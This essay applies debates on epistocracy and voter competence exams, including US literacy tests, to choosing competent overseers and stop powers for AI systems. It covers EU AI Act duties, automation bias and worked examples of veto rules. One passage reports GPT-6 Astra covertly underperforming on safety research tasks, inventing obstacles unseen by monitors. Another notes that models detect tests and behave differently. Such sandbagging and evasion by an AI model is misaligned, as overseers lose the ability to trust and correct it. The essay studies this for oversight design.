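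The comparison with voting ages makes the exam look fairer than it is. A voting age excludes everyone for the same number of years, whereas an exam could exclude one person for life and her neighbour not at all. Brennan answers that almost anyone could pass with enough effort, but this takes much less effort for people with free time and good schooling. Bhatia (2020), in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, points out that bad government can also keep adults from getting the education they need to pass an exam, but it cannot stop a child from reaching the voting age.

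*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee that those who keep it will decide competently, although the comparison with juries assumes that an exam would solve the problem. Brennan's principle applies to every decision, so if voters passed the exam and then voted carelessly, their incompetent decision would be a wrong in addition to the exam itself. The exam is therefore the smaller wrong only if it makes incompetent decisions much rarer. Brennan expects some improvement but admits that nobody knows, and he suggests trying the exam first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

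### Five kinds of limit

An exam that decides who may vote is one way to tie power to competence. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and Brennan's later book *Against Democracy* (2016) discusses a council of experts that could veto badly made laws. Other limits are so familiar that few people think of them as epistocratic.

| Limit | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
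| Exclusion | Only those who show competence may vote | Brennan's exam |
| Extra votes | Everyone votes, but some votes count for more | Mill's plural voting |
| Expert veto | Everyone votes, but experts can block a law | Brennan's council |
| Qualifications for office | Only qualified people may hold certain posts | A law degree for judges |
| Limits on what a body may decide | Some questions are outside its powers | Constitutional rights that a majority cannot remove |

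These limits can lead to different results. Suppose that 1,000 people vote on a proposal. Of the 300 who would pass an exam, 200 support it. Of the other 700, 250 support it. With equal votes, the proposal loses by 550 to 450. If only those who passed can vote, it wins by 200 to 100. If they have three votes each and everyone else has one, it wins by 850 to 750, but if they have two each, the result is a tie. A council with a veto makes no difference here, because it can block a law but cannot pass one that the voters have wrongly rejected.

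Qualifications for office leave everyone's vote intact but narrow the choice of candidates. They can exclude people for disadvantages they did not choose. Bhatia mentions laws in India and Pakistan that barred people without enough schooling from elected office, although both governments acknowledged that many of these people had never had access to schooling.

A milder kind of exclusion would require training instead of an exam. *Citizens Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (Blog of the APA, 2026) suggests that citizens could keep the right to vote by periodically attending classes on politics. Nobody could fail, so officials would have no pass mark to manipulate. But attendance doesn't show that anyone has learned anything, and people who work long hours would find it harder to attend.

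Experts can also receive binding power over a narrow field. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends this arrangement for subjects such as public health and climate science. Scientists already have standards for recognising expertise in these fields, so politicians need not invent a test of political wisdom. For example, a weather service's finding could trigger a disaster agency's emergency powers without action by a president or governor. Jeffrey would keep citizens involved by having the experts give them several options rather than a single command.

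This seems more practical than an exam for voters, but it is hard to separate technical questions from political ones. One of Jeffrey's own examples is the World Trade Organization's ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products. That dispute depended largely on whether the ban protected public morals, a question on which trade experts have no special competence. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate how likely a flood is, but someone still has to decide how much risk justifies forcing people from their homes.

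### Why knowing better does not make someone boss

Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people may rule because they know more. For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat, but she has no right to make you eat it.

Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be. This is a good defence of disqualification, but it gives much less support to extra votes or an expert veto, which give people additional power because of what they know. Disqualification also increases the power of those who keep the vote. If 700 of 1,000 voters lose it, each remaining voter's share of formal power rises from 1/1,000 to 1/300, and those 300 gain power over people who have none over them in return. Brennan still has to explain why they are entitled to this power.

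In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) calls this one-sided relationship asymmetrical subjection. Democracy makes the relationship mutual, although each person is still subject to laws that mostly reflect other people's wills. Estlund explores the idea that people have a right to this mutuality, but he doubts that the right can be absolute. Parents may overrule a small child who is about to make a serious mistake, and few people object to excluding small children from elections. A large enough gap in competence might therefore also justify excluding some adults. Estlund does not conclude that it does, but he thinks democrats owe an explanation of why the competence threshold should stay where it is. Kolodny's objection to social hierarchy faces the same difficulty, since someone could ask how much injustice people should tolerate to avoid a small amount of hierarchy.

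Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, responds to epistocracy without relying on equality. He distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other basis. The first claim can be true only if obedience helps people do what they already have good reason to do, which requires that they be able to recognise the expert.

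Suppose you judge a moral question correctly 70% of the time, a real expert does so 90% of the time, and an impostor 30%. If you pick the real expert with probability *p*, obeying the person you pick gives you the right answer with probability 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*). This is higher than 70% only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If you can't tell experts from impostors that reliably, you do better by relying on your own judgment.

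People can often recognise practical experts without sharing their skill. Someone who cannot make a shoe can still tell whether it fits. But Viehoff argues that you can check a moral expert's record only against your own considered moral views. People who disagree about morality will therefore pick different experts, and nobody will have authority over the whole community. It would not help for everyone to obey whoever holds a title that usually goes with wisdom, because ambitious people would acquire the title without being wise, and citizens who did not know why they were obeying would not notice.

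Kogelmann (2022) makes a related objection in *Finding the Epistocrats*, arguing that epistocrats, who want to give competent voters more power, have no way to identify those voters.

Viehoff's argument is convincing against a general duty to obey the wise, but it does not rule out much of epistocracy. Brennan's exam does not require anyone to obey another person because that person is wise. Viehoff also accepts that voters and constitution-writers have some reason to prefer competent office-holders. If an office already has authority, people benefit from having a better person in it even if they cannot tell that she is better. He adds that they may have to set this reason aside when the office gets its authority from a procedure that treats everyone as equals. On his account, it is easier to justify requiring a judge to know the law than removing people's votes in the hope of getting better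 judges.

### What excluded people know

A competence exam might exclude people whose knowledge a government needs. Estlund worries that those who pass may share biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. In surveys in the United States, Black and Hispanic respondents score lower on political knowledge than white respondents, and women score lower than men. Bhatia attributes these gaps partly to unequal access to the schools and workplaces where people acquire such knowledge. Brennan accepts that an exam could exclude more people from disadvantaged groups. He compares the exam to requiring surgeons to have medical degrees, which he considers reasonable even if past oppression has kept some people out of medical school.

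The comparison with surgery is weaker than it looks. An operation can succeed even if the patient knows nothing about surgery, but a legislature that wants to fix a corrupt welfare office needs to hear from the people who deal with that office. Bhatia claims only that others cannot judge a person's interests well without talking to that person, not that everyone is the best judge of their own interests.

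Mill thought that people without a vote could still influence voters through public discussion. Bhatia gives two reasons to doubt that this would be enough. Politicians have less reason to listen to people who cannot vote them out. And once the state has labelled someone incompetent, others will take her less seriously even on subjects she knows well. For example, a man who fails an exam on the structure of government may know a great deal about how a tax affects his trade.

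Privileged people may also avoid learning about harms they benefit from. Bhatia cites an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) in which participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. When they knew the consequences for the stranger, they tended to give up a little so that the stranger received much more. When the stranger's payoff was hidden, more of them took the larger sum for themselves, and most of those who did had chosen not to reveal the payoff, although doing so took only a click. The experiment is good evidence that people sometimes prefer not to know, but much weaker evidence that those who pass a political exam would be more prone to this than everyone else.

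Several critics also argue that well-informed voters are more partisan and more likely to dismiss evidence they dislike. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, replies that the studies set a low bar for being well informed. One used 17 questions on general political knowledge and split participants at the median. An Italian study used only three questions, about who held certain posts and how many deputies sat in the lower house. These findings are therefore a problem for an easy voter exam, but not much of one for a council whose members must have mastered economics or political science.

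### Capture and the American literacy tests

Even a sensible exam needs someone to write and mark it, and governments have an interest in who passes. A governing party could keep itself in power by choosing questions that its own supporters are more likely to answer correctly. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, calls this danger "selection capture". It is a form of political capture, in which those who control an institution use it to stay in power.

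Gibbons argues that critics exaggerate how easy it would be to rig a voter exam. Opponents could challenge a biased exam in court, as Americans have challenged racially drawn electoral districts. They could also find out what the exam was likely to cover and teach their supporters the answers. He admits that courts may side with the government or refuse to hear the case, and that finding voters who already know something is easier than teaching those who don't.

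American history offers a test of both defences. Connecticut and Massachusetts introduced literacy tests for voters in the 1850s, largely to keep out Irish immigrants. From 1890, southern states adopted tests to disenfranchise Black citizens without mentioning race, because the Constitution forbade them to exclude voters on that ground. Mississippi's new constitution required voters to read any section of it, or to understand or reasonably interpret a section read to them. A local registrar chose the section and judged the answer. In 1898 Louisiana exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, and the sons and grandsons of those men. Black men there did not yet have the vote in early 1867, so the exemption mainly allowed white men who could not read to register.

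Black voter registration in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,300 in 1900. Literacy tests were only one cause. Southern states also used poll taxes, property requirements and violence.

Registrars marked literacy tests dishonestly for decades. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court described how a registrar in Forrest County, Mississippi, had rejected six Black applicants with university degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. It also noted that a Louisiana registrar had accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's interpretation of the state constitution.

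Courts gave little protection for most of this period. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules in 1898. In 1915 it struck down an exemption like Louisiana's, but literacy tests remained legal, and in 1959 it still allowed a state to require literacy if it applied the test fairly. Congress suspended the tests in much of the South through the Voting Rights Act of 1965, extended the ban to the whole country in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from about 7% before the 1965 act to about 60% in 1967, partly because federal officials registered voters directly.

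Opponents also tried to adapt, much as Gibbons suggests. From 1957, Septima Clark and other activists taught Black adults to read well enough to register to vote, in citizenship schools that began on Johns Island, South Carolina. But lessons could not help an applicant whose registrar had already decided to fail him. Gibbons mainly worries about the choice of questions, whereas southern registrars also controlled the marking. Publishing the questions and marking the answers anonymously would remove much of the danger of biased marking, but a party could still choose questions that favoured its supporters.

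The southern tests were designed to exclude Black voters, so they are weak evidence about an exam honestly meant to select competent voters. They are much better evidence of how long a captured test can last. Bhatia also argues that comparisons of epistocracy with democracy should use either the ideal forms of both or their actual forms. Brennan judges democracy by how voters actually behave, so he should also consider how officials have run voter tests.

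Gibbons also replies that capture threatens many institutions that people support. A government can abuse restrictions on speech to silence its critics, or use immigration and tax policy to change who lives and votes in the country. If the risk of capture rules out epistocracy, he argues, it may rule out these powers as well. The reply has some force, but people who pay an abusive tax can still vote against the government. People who fail a captured exam lose their vote, and those who pass have an interest in keeping them excluded.

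### Power without a vote or an office

These competence limits apply to power that an identifiable rule gives someone. Giavazzi's *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* defines such limits on voting as formal mechanisms that make participation depend on sufficient political competence. A state can require people to pass a test before they vote or become judges, but it can hardly require one before they use wealth, eloquence or friendship with a minister to gain influence.

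If a cleaner and a billionaire both failed Brennan's proposed voter exam, the cleaner would lose most of her political power, while the billionaire could still fund campaigns, buy a newspaper and telephone the finance minister. The exam would therefore weaken ignorant people who have only a vote, and leave ignorant people with money or contacts almost as powerful as before. Brennan recognises that formal and actual power differ (he observes that he and Barack Obama have equal voting rights but very unequal influence), but his exam addresses only formal power.

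Read literally, the competence principle applies to bodies that decide and impose their decisions by force. It does not condemn a billionaire donor who only persuades a minister, because the minister is free to ignore him. Brennan could add that the state distributes votes and is responsible for who gets them, but does not distribute personal influence.

Brennan's reason for the principle nevertheless applies just as strongly. He objects to incompetent decisions because they expose people to undue risks they cannot escape. If the minister adopts a ruinous policy because an ignorant donor recommended it, the public is in the same position as if the minister had thought of it himself. If a juror's rich uncle persuades the jury over dinner to convict because of a theory he has read about, the defendant has as strong a complaint as against Brennan's irrational jury. A court that learned of the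 dinner could set the verdict aside without examining the uncle's competence.

The principle therefore implies that decisions resting on incompetent influence, formal or informal, are wrong, but not that the state should test everyone who has influence. To test people before they could publish an opinion or speak to a minister, the state would need a censor, who would be at least as easy to capture as an examiner.

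One alternative is to limit how much influence anyone can buy. *An Epistemic Argument for an Egalitarian Public Sphere* argues that rich people can drown out the political speech of the poor because citizens have limited attention for politics. Citizens then hear a narrower range of arguments, so they know less. The essay favours strict limits on campaign contributions, public funding of campaigns, or both. These measures would reduce the billionaire's power without anyone having to judge his competence, but they would equally restrict a well-informed rich donor.

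Limits on the political power of wealth also have an advantage over an exam in the debate about equality. Estlund observes that John Rawls, who wanted citizens to have roughly equal chances of political influence, worried mainly about the power of wealth. It is easier to show that this power threatens just decisions than to show that extra power for competent people does. Someone who accepts Brennan's principle but doubts his exam could therefore reasonably start by limiting the political power of wealth.

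A second alternative is to apply the requirement to the person who makes the binding decision. The law can require a minister to gather evidence, disclose whom she consulted and give reasons, and can let a court cancel a decision that has no adequate basis. This addresses the donor's influence at the point where it affects other people. A minister can still invent respectable reasons for a choice she made to please a friend. The requirement also cannot be applied to voters, who cast secret ballots and owe nobody an explanation. The competence principle is therefore easier to enforce against officials, whose individual decisions can do the most damage, than against the voters for whom Brennan designed his exam.

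## Choosing overseers who are competent to judge

An order to shut down a model that hospitals rely on is a high-stakes decision that binds people who had no part in making it. Under Brennan's competence principle, they could object if whoever gave the order was unfit to judge. An engineer who understands the model better than anyone may still be a poor overseer if her employer can dismiss her, she needs a month to decide, or she hopes to find that the model is safe. Anyone choosing an overseer therefore has to compare the candidates' knowledge, independence, speed and good faith.

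### What European law will require of overseers

From December 2027, Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system for a sensitive purpose ("deployers") to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Gardhouse and colleagues find no other explicit human oversight duty for deployers. They read the duty to monitor the system as requiring only passive observation, apart from the duty to suspend a risky system.

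*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the Act requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee, and the deployer to find and organise those people. This division makes it harder to address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, because the bias shows up in the deployer's staff but the provider designed the screen that may encourage it.

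Suppose a bank appoints a loan officer, Maria, to oversee a credit model. She takes a two-day course and may override the model whenever she likes, but each override takes half an hour and the bank pays her a bonus for every file she closes. She formally has competence, training and authority, but she will probably seldom override the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets stricter conditions. Her training should include cases in which the system was wrong, and overriding it should not hurt her career, even if her employer measures how many files she handles. She also needs to see how confident the system is, and what drove its answer, when she decides.

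These conditions will be harder for a regulator to check than a training certificate, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls such procedural checks a poor proxy for real oversight. It cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, so their professional training had not protected them from it. The figure does not show that AI made them worse overall. The bank could test Maria more directly by slipping applications with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches.

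### What makes human oversight work

Legislators relied on human reviewers well before the AI Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

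Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to rubber-stamp every decision. Giving officials real discretion did not help much, because people are bad at telling which of a machine's answers to reject. London police officers judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release.

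Green also argued that an ineffective reviewer does harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing because trial judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. If a score misleads a judge, the vendor can blame the judge. Green wanted agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

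Green's study drew largely on evidence from older predictive tools and considered only people who judge one output at a time. Even in that setting, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception because they overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Later researchers have therefore asked what conditions make oversight work.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able and willing to act, and some available action must reduce the risk. If any of these conditions is missing, the others may achieve nothing. An engineer who notices and understands a warning cannot help if she lacks permission to stop the model. Even with permission, she may reasonably hesitate if her only option is to cut off a whole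 hospital's access to it.

The paper also proposes dividing the work among several people. A radiologist can correct a single scan, but only someone who compares thousands of scans will notice that the system is getting worse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly distinguishes an overseer from an employee who must approve every decision. The overseer is prepared to monitor the process and intervene, but it runs without her until she does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this arrangement can protect people better than requiring approval for every decision.

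According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are usually either experts in the field where the system works or people trained to detect AI failures. Deciding whether to stop a frontier model requires both kinds of expertise. For example, a doctor can judge how taking the model offline will affect patients, while an AI specialist can assess the risks of leaving it running.

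People cannot follow an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions a minute. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that they do more of their oversight in advance, by specifying what the agent may do, and inspect its conduct afterwards. It suggests the AI Act could make deployers responsible for this. The approach lets people oversee a system that acts faster than they can, but it protects only against dangers they have foreseen.

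Overseers can also lose competence after they are appointed. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. They cite an observational study of Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in about 22% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall. An organisation that wants its overseers to stay competent should probably still make them do some of the work without AI.

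### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough judgement of six possible overseers of a frontier model.

| | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Threat to good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Best access to the system | Low | Minutes or hours | Stopping costs it money |
| **Agency** | Depends on staff and access | Varies with political control | Hours to months | Favouritism or retaliation |
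| **Court** | Little technical knowledge | High | Usually weeks to years | Slight, since judges give public reasons |
| **Outside evaluator** | Good on what it tests | Depends on who pays and grants access | Days or weeks | Wants more work from developers |
| **Public** | Knows its own interests | High, but open to persuasion | Months | Prejudice or indifference |
| **AI system** | Broad, with uneven judgement | Low if the developer built it | Seconds | Aims that nobody intended |

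Developers know the most and can act fastest, but outsiders often depend on what developers choose to report. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first published a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the company had cut the figure to 2% within three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, which makes it more plausible that the change was an honest correction. But anyone who had to judge the model before the change would have relied on a figure about twice as high as the one OpenAI settled on.

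An expert agency can produce its own test results, though they may not stay useful for long. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The result was important, but the institute could treat it only as a minimum measure of the model's ability, and a much more capable model would get the same top mark. The agency also needs the developer's cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not verify the final safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model.

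Agencies do better when they can compel companies to report and can punish them. Rost credits the US Food and Drug Administration for its power to recall devices, its public reporting of harms and its open advisory committees. Having expert officials does not make an agency's decisions independent. The Commerce Department, for example, acted at the president's direction when it ordered two Anthropic models offline in June.

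Courts are more independent, but they may be unable to examine the system. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on risk scores, the court could not verify how COMPAS worked because its method was a trade secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limitations and forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence. Rost observes that anyone with statistical training could have assessed COMPAS if given access, so a court could solve this problem by ordering disclosure and appointing an expert. A court's slowness is harder to fix. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a judge granted temporary relief within weeks but did not rule on the designation until late August. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing a decision to stop a system than to ordering the stop in an emergency.

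Outside evaluators combine technical skill with some independence from the developer. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, so it has a commercial reason not to offend them. Publishing the results helps, because other researchers can challenge them. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see much more, and OpenAI has agreed to admit some (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*, 2026), but a laboratory can usually also remove them.

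The public is hard to bribe, but consulting it takes time. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers questions, hears competing arguments, discusses them in small groups and answers again. The result indicates what the public would think if it had studied the subject, though only about the options the organisers offered. They want AI summaries of public opinion to guide decisions without binding anyone, because there is no single collective will for a machine to discover. A process like this could help decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is too slow for deciding whether to stop a model that night.

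### How well experts and AI systems judge safety research

AI systems are the only candidates fast enough to watch other AI systems continuously. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they also have good judgement about safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals answering 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

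Before discussion, researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement across all judgements afterwards was 49%. But when researchers still felt strongly confident after a discussion, others agreed with them 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal in 77% of these pairs.

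The best model tested in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed in 60% of cases, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the benchmark contains only cases on which a human was sure. With 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten points. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable had no web search and did little reasoning. The ten-minute figure is right, since 150 minutes of reading and discussion covered 15 proposals. The results don't show how well experts or models could do with a week.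 Even so, the human results are a reason not to give one expert the final word on a hard safety question, however good her credentials.

AI systems do much better on tasks where success can be measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. It is therefore easier to trust an AI overseer to detect a measurable trigger, such as an agent leaving its permitted network, than to judge whether a research plan is wise.

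An AI overseer's judgments also depend on how it is prompted. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every research proposal that experts considered sound, but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A test using only sound proposals would have missed this weakness. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals the model caught to 55.6%, but lowered the share of sound proposals it accepted to 74.4%.

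An AI system might also fail to do its best. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions on safety tasks. They gave it matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety tasks and 16% in the capabilities tasks, according to OpenAI's account in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Its written reasoning usually showed no decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

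Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it treated the tasks as suspicious and did less instead of refusing openly. That would be much less sinister than sabotage, but an overseer that quietly does less when the subject is safety is unsuitable for the job whatever the reason. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, which is some evidence of its good faith.

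### When a second overseer helps

Every candidate has a weakness, and whether appointing two overseers helps depends on how the rule combines their judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of an AI system's decisions are dangerous. Missing a dangerous decision does 1,000 units of harm, and stopping a harmless one does 10. The developer catches 60% of dangerous decisions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. The agency catches 80% but wrongly stops 5%.

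If the developer decides alone, the expected loss per decision is about 8.1. Missed dangers contribute 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 8, and wrongful stops contribute 0.98 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.1. The table gives the other results, assuming that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Who can stop a decision | Dangers missed | Harmless decisions stopped | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 40% | 1% | 8.1 |
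| Agency alone | 20% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Either of them | 8% | 5.95% | 2.2 |
| Only both together | 52% | 0.05% | 10.4 |

Letting either overseer stop the system works best, because a danger gets through only if both miss it (0.4 × 0.2 = 8%). Requiring both to agree before stopping it is the worst of the four arrangements, and is even slightly worse than stopping every decision without looking, which would have an expected loss of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

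The AI Act already has a rule like this for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so any one of them can block the action. The law can exempt uses such as policing and border control.

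Whether a second veto helps depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does. Adding the agency's veto to the developer's catches another 32% of dangers, which prevents 0.02 × 0.32 × 1,000 = 6.4 units of harm per decision. It also stops another 4.95% of harmless decisions, or 0.0485 wrongful stops per decision overall. The second veto therefore does more harm than good if a wrongful stop does more than 6.4 ÷ 0.0485, or about 132, units of harm. Pausing a chatbot for an hour might do less harm than that relative to the danger, while cutting off a model that runs hospital equipment might do more.

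A veto can lose its benefit if the agency and the developer make the same errors. If the agency sees only the developer's own test results and never catches a danger that the developer missed, its veto adds only wrongful stops, and the expected loss rises from 8.1 to 8.6. If it catches half of the dangers that the developer misses, instead of 80%, the veto stops being worthwhile at about 82. An agency with its own tests and its own access to the model is therefore more useful than one that only reads the company's report, however carefully. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model is a poor check on the first because it tends to make the same errors.

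The effects of bad faith depend on whether the developer or the agency is dishonest. Suppose the developer ignores half of the dangers it finds because stopping would reduce its sales. The expected loss when it decides alone rises from 8.1 to 14.1. If the agency can also stop the system on its own, the loss is only 3.4, but if both must agree to stop it, the loss is 15.2. Suppose instead that the developer is honest and political capture has turned the agency against the company, so that it stops 30% of harmless decisions. The agency's veto is then no longer worthwhile once the loss from a wrongful stop reaches about 22, down from 132. A separate power to stop the system therefore protects the public well against a dishonest developer, but it needs a quick appeal in case the agency is dishonest.

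### Who should decide what a mistake costs

Engineers can try to measure how many dangers an overseer catches, but they have no special ability to decide that missing a danger is a hundred times as bad as wrongly stopping a system, especially when the two mistakes harm different people. The same problem arises when developers choose which values to build into AI systems.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare an epistocratic approach to choosing an AI system's values, in which experts on ethics and other norms decide, with a democratic one, in which the affected people decide. Reasonable people disagree about which values are correct, and even about whether any are, so a developer cannot justify its choice by pointing to values everyone knows to be correct. Supporters of the democratic approach want a fair political procedure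 to provide the justification instead.

Supporters of the democratic approach may also argue that the public chooses better. People often know what is good for them, and experts may share biases that harm others. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group can also be more reliable than its members. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if all 101 copy the same newspaper, the majority is right only as often as the newspaper. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts could also use the theorem, by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

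Another argument is that even wise experts may have no right to impose their values on everyone who uses an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum find this coercion argument more promising than the complaint that experts would gain illegitimate authority. But they think its defenders must still show that a system's values can coerce its users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that experts could not avoid it in some other way. Steingrüber and Baum also want safeguards against monopoly, which would leave users with no other model to switch to.

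They suggest combining the two approaches. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could veto some or add any that are missing. For a stop power, a simpler division seems reasonable. Experts would estimate how likely a danger is and how often the overseers err, and an elected body, advised by something like a deliberative poll, would decide how much risk to accept. Experts would still have influence, because how they describe the danger affects how much people fear it. But citizens could see which part of the decision was a forecast and which was a choice about whose losses count.

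### Whether people can oversee what they cannot understand

Allocating oversight rights assumes that somebody can tell a dangerous decision from a harmless one. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always relied on a similar assumption, that rulers and the people they govern have minds of roughly the same kind and power. He calls this cognitive comparability. When it holds, citizens can follow a ruler's reasons, recognise an abuse and judge the ruler's record.

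Rost tests what happens without it by imagining a superintelligent AI system with authority over a limited field. He asks whether the arrangement would be legitimate, accountable, open to correction, free of domination, confined to its proper scope and resilient under stress, and he finds structural failures on four of these six criteria. He thinks better institutions might keep the system within its scope and make the arrangement resilient. But he sees no institutional remedy if citizens cannot understand the reasons for decisions that bind them, or can never effectively contest the power of a system so much more capable than they are. He thinks these problems need new political theory.

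He also finds that the checks begin to fail together. A legislature, a court and a newspaper are useful partly because each may notice what the others miss. If none of them can understand the system, they all miss the same things. This is the case in the worked example where the agency never catches what the developer missed, and adding more overseers of the same kind would not help.

Rost's companion study looks for early signs of this in six existing arrangements. Disclosure would largely have solved the problem with COMPAS, but recent frontier models can detect tests and behave differently during them, so even full access to their weights may not reveal what they will do in use. Rost rated all six arrangements himself. He also acknowledges that the most capable systems in his sample had the weakest institutions, so the study cannot show whether the gap in ability or the weak institutions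 caused the strain.

The assumption is probably too strong for oversight today. People often control things they do not understand by checking the results, as a patient can tell whether a treatment has relieved her pain. This works less well when the harm appears years later or when the system can influence the evidence. Rost himself cites research in which weaker supervisors partly oversaw stronger models. He also proposes that using any power to override an AI system should not require abilities that its holder lacks, which is a sensible test for now.

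A person with a simple off switch can meet that test but may still not know when to use it. If overseers could not tell dangerous decisions from harmless ones at all, they could only stop everything or stop nothing. With the numbers used above, stopping everything would be better if the loss from a wrongful stop were below about 20, and worse if it were higher. Overseers who fall far behind the system could therefore use their power to stop it only while society could do without the system.

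## Writing a power to stop an AI system

A power to stop an AI system can fail because of its wording, even if its holder is competent and honest. Perez asks four questions about any such power. What can people technically stop, and at what risk? Who may order a stop? What evidence justifies the order? Whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists?

All four questions are easy to answer for the red stop button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, for more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man whose clothing had caught in the steps. None of them pressed the button, and he later died. The questions have no easy answers for an AI system, so the drafter has to settle more in advance: who holds the power, what triggers it, what it applies to, which graded measures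 are available, what deadline applies, how its use is reviewed, how the system is restarted, and how the procedure is rehearsed.

### Two proposals that are not yet law

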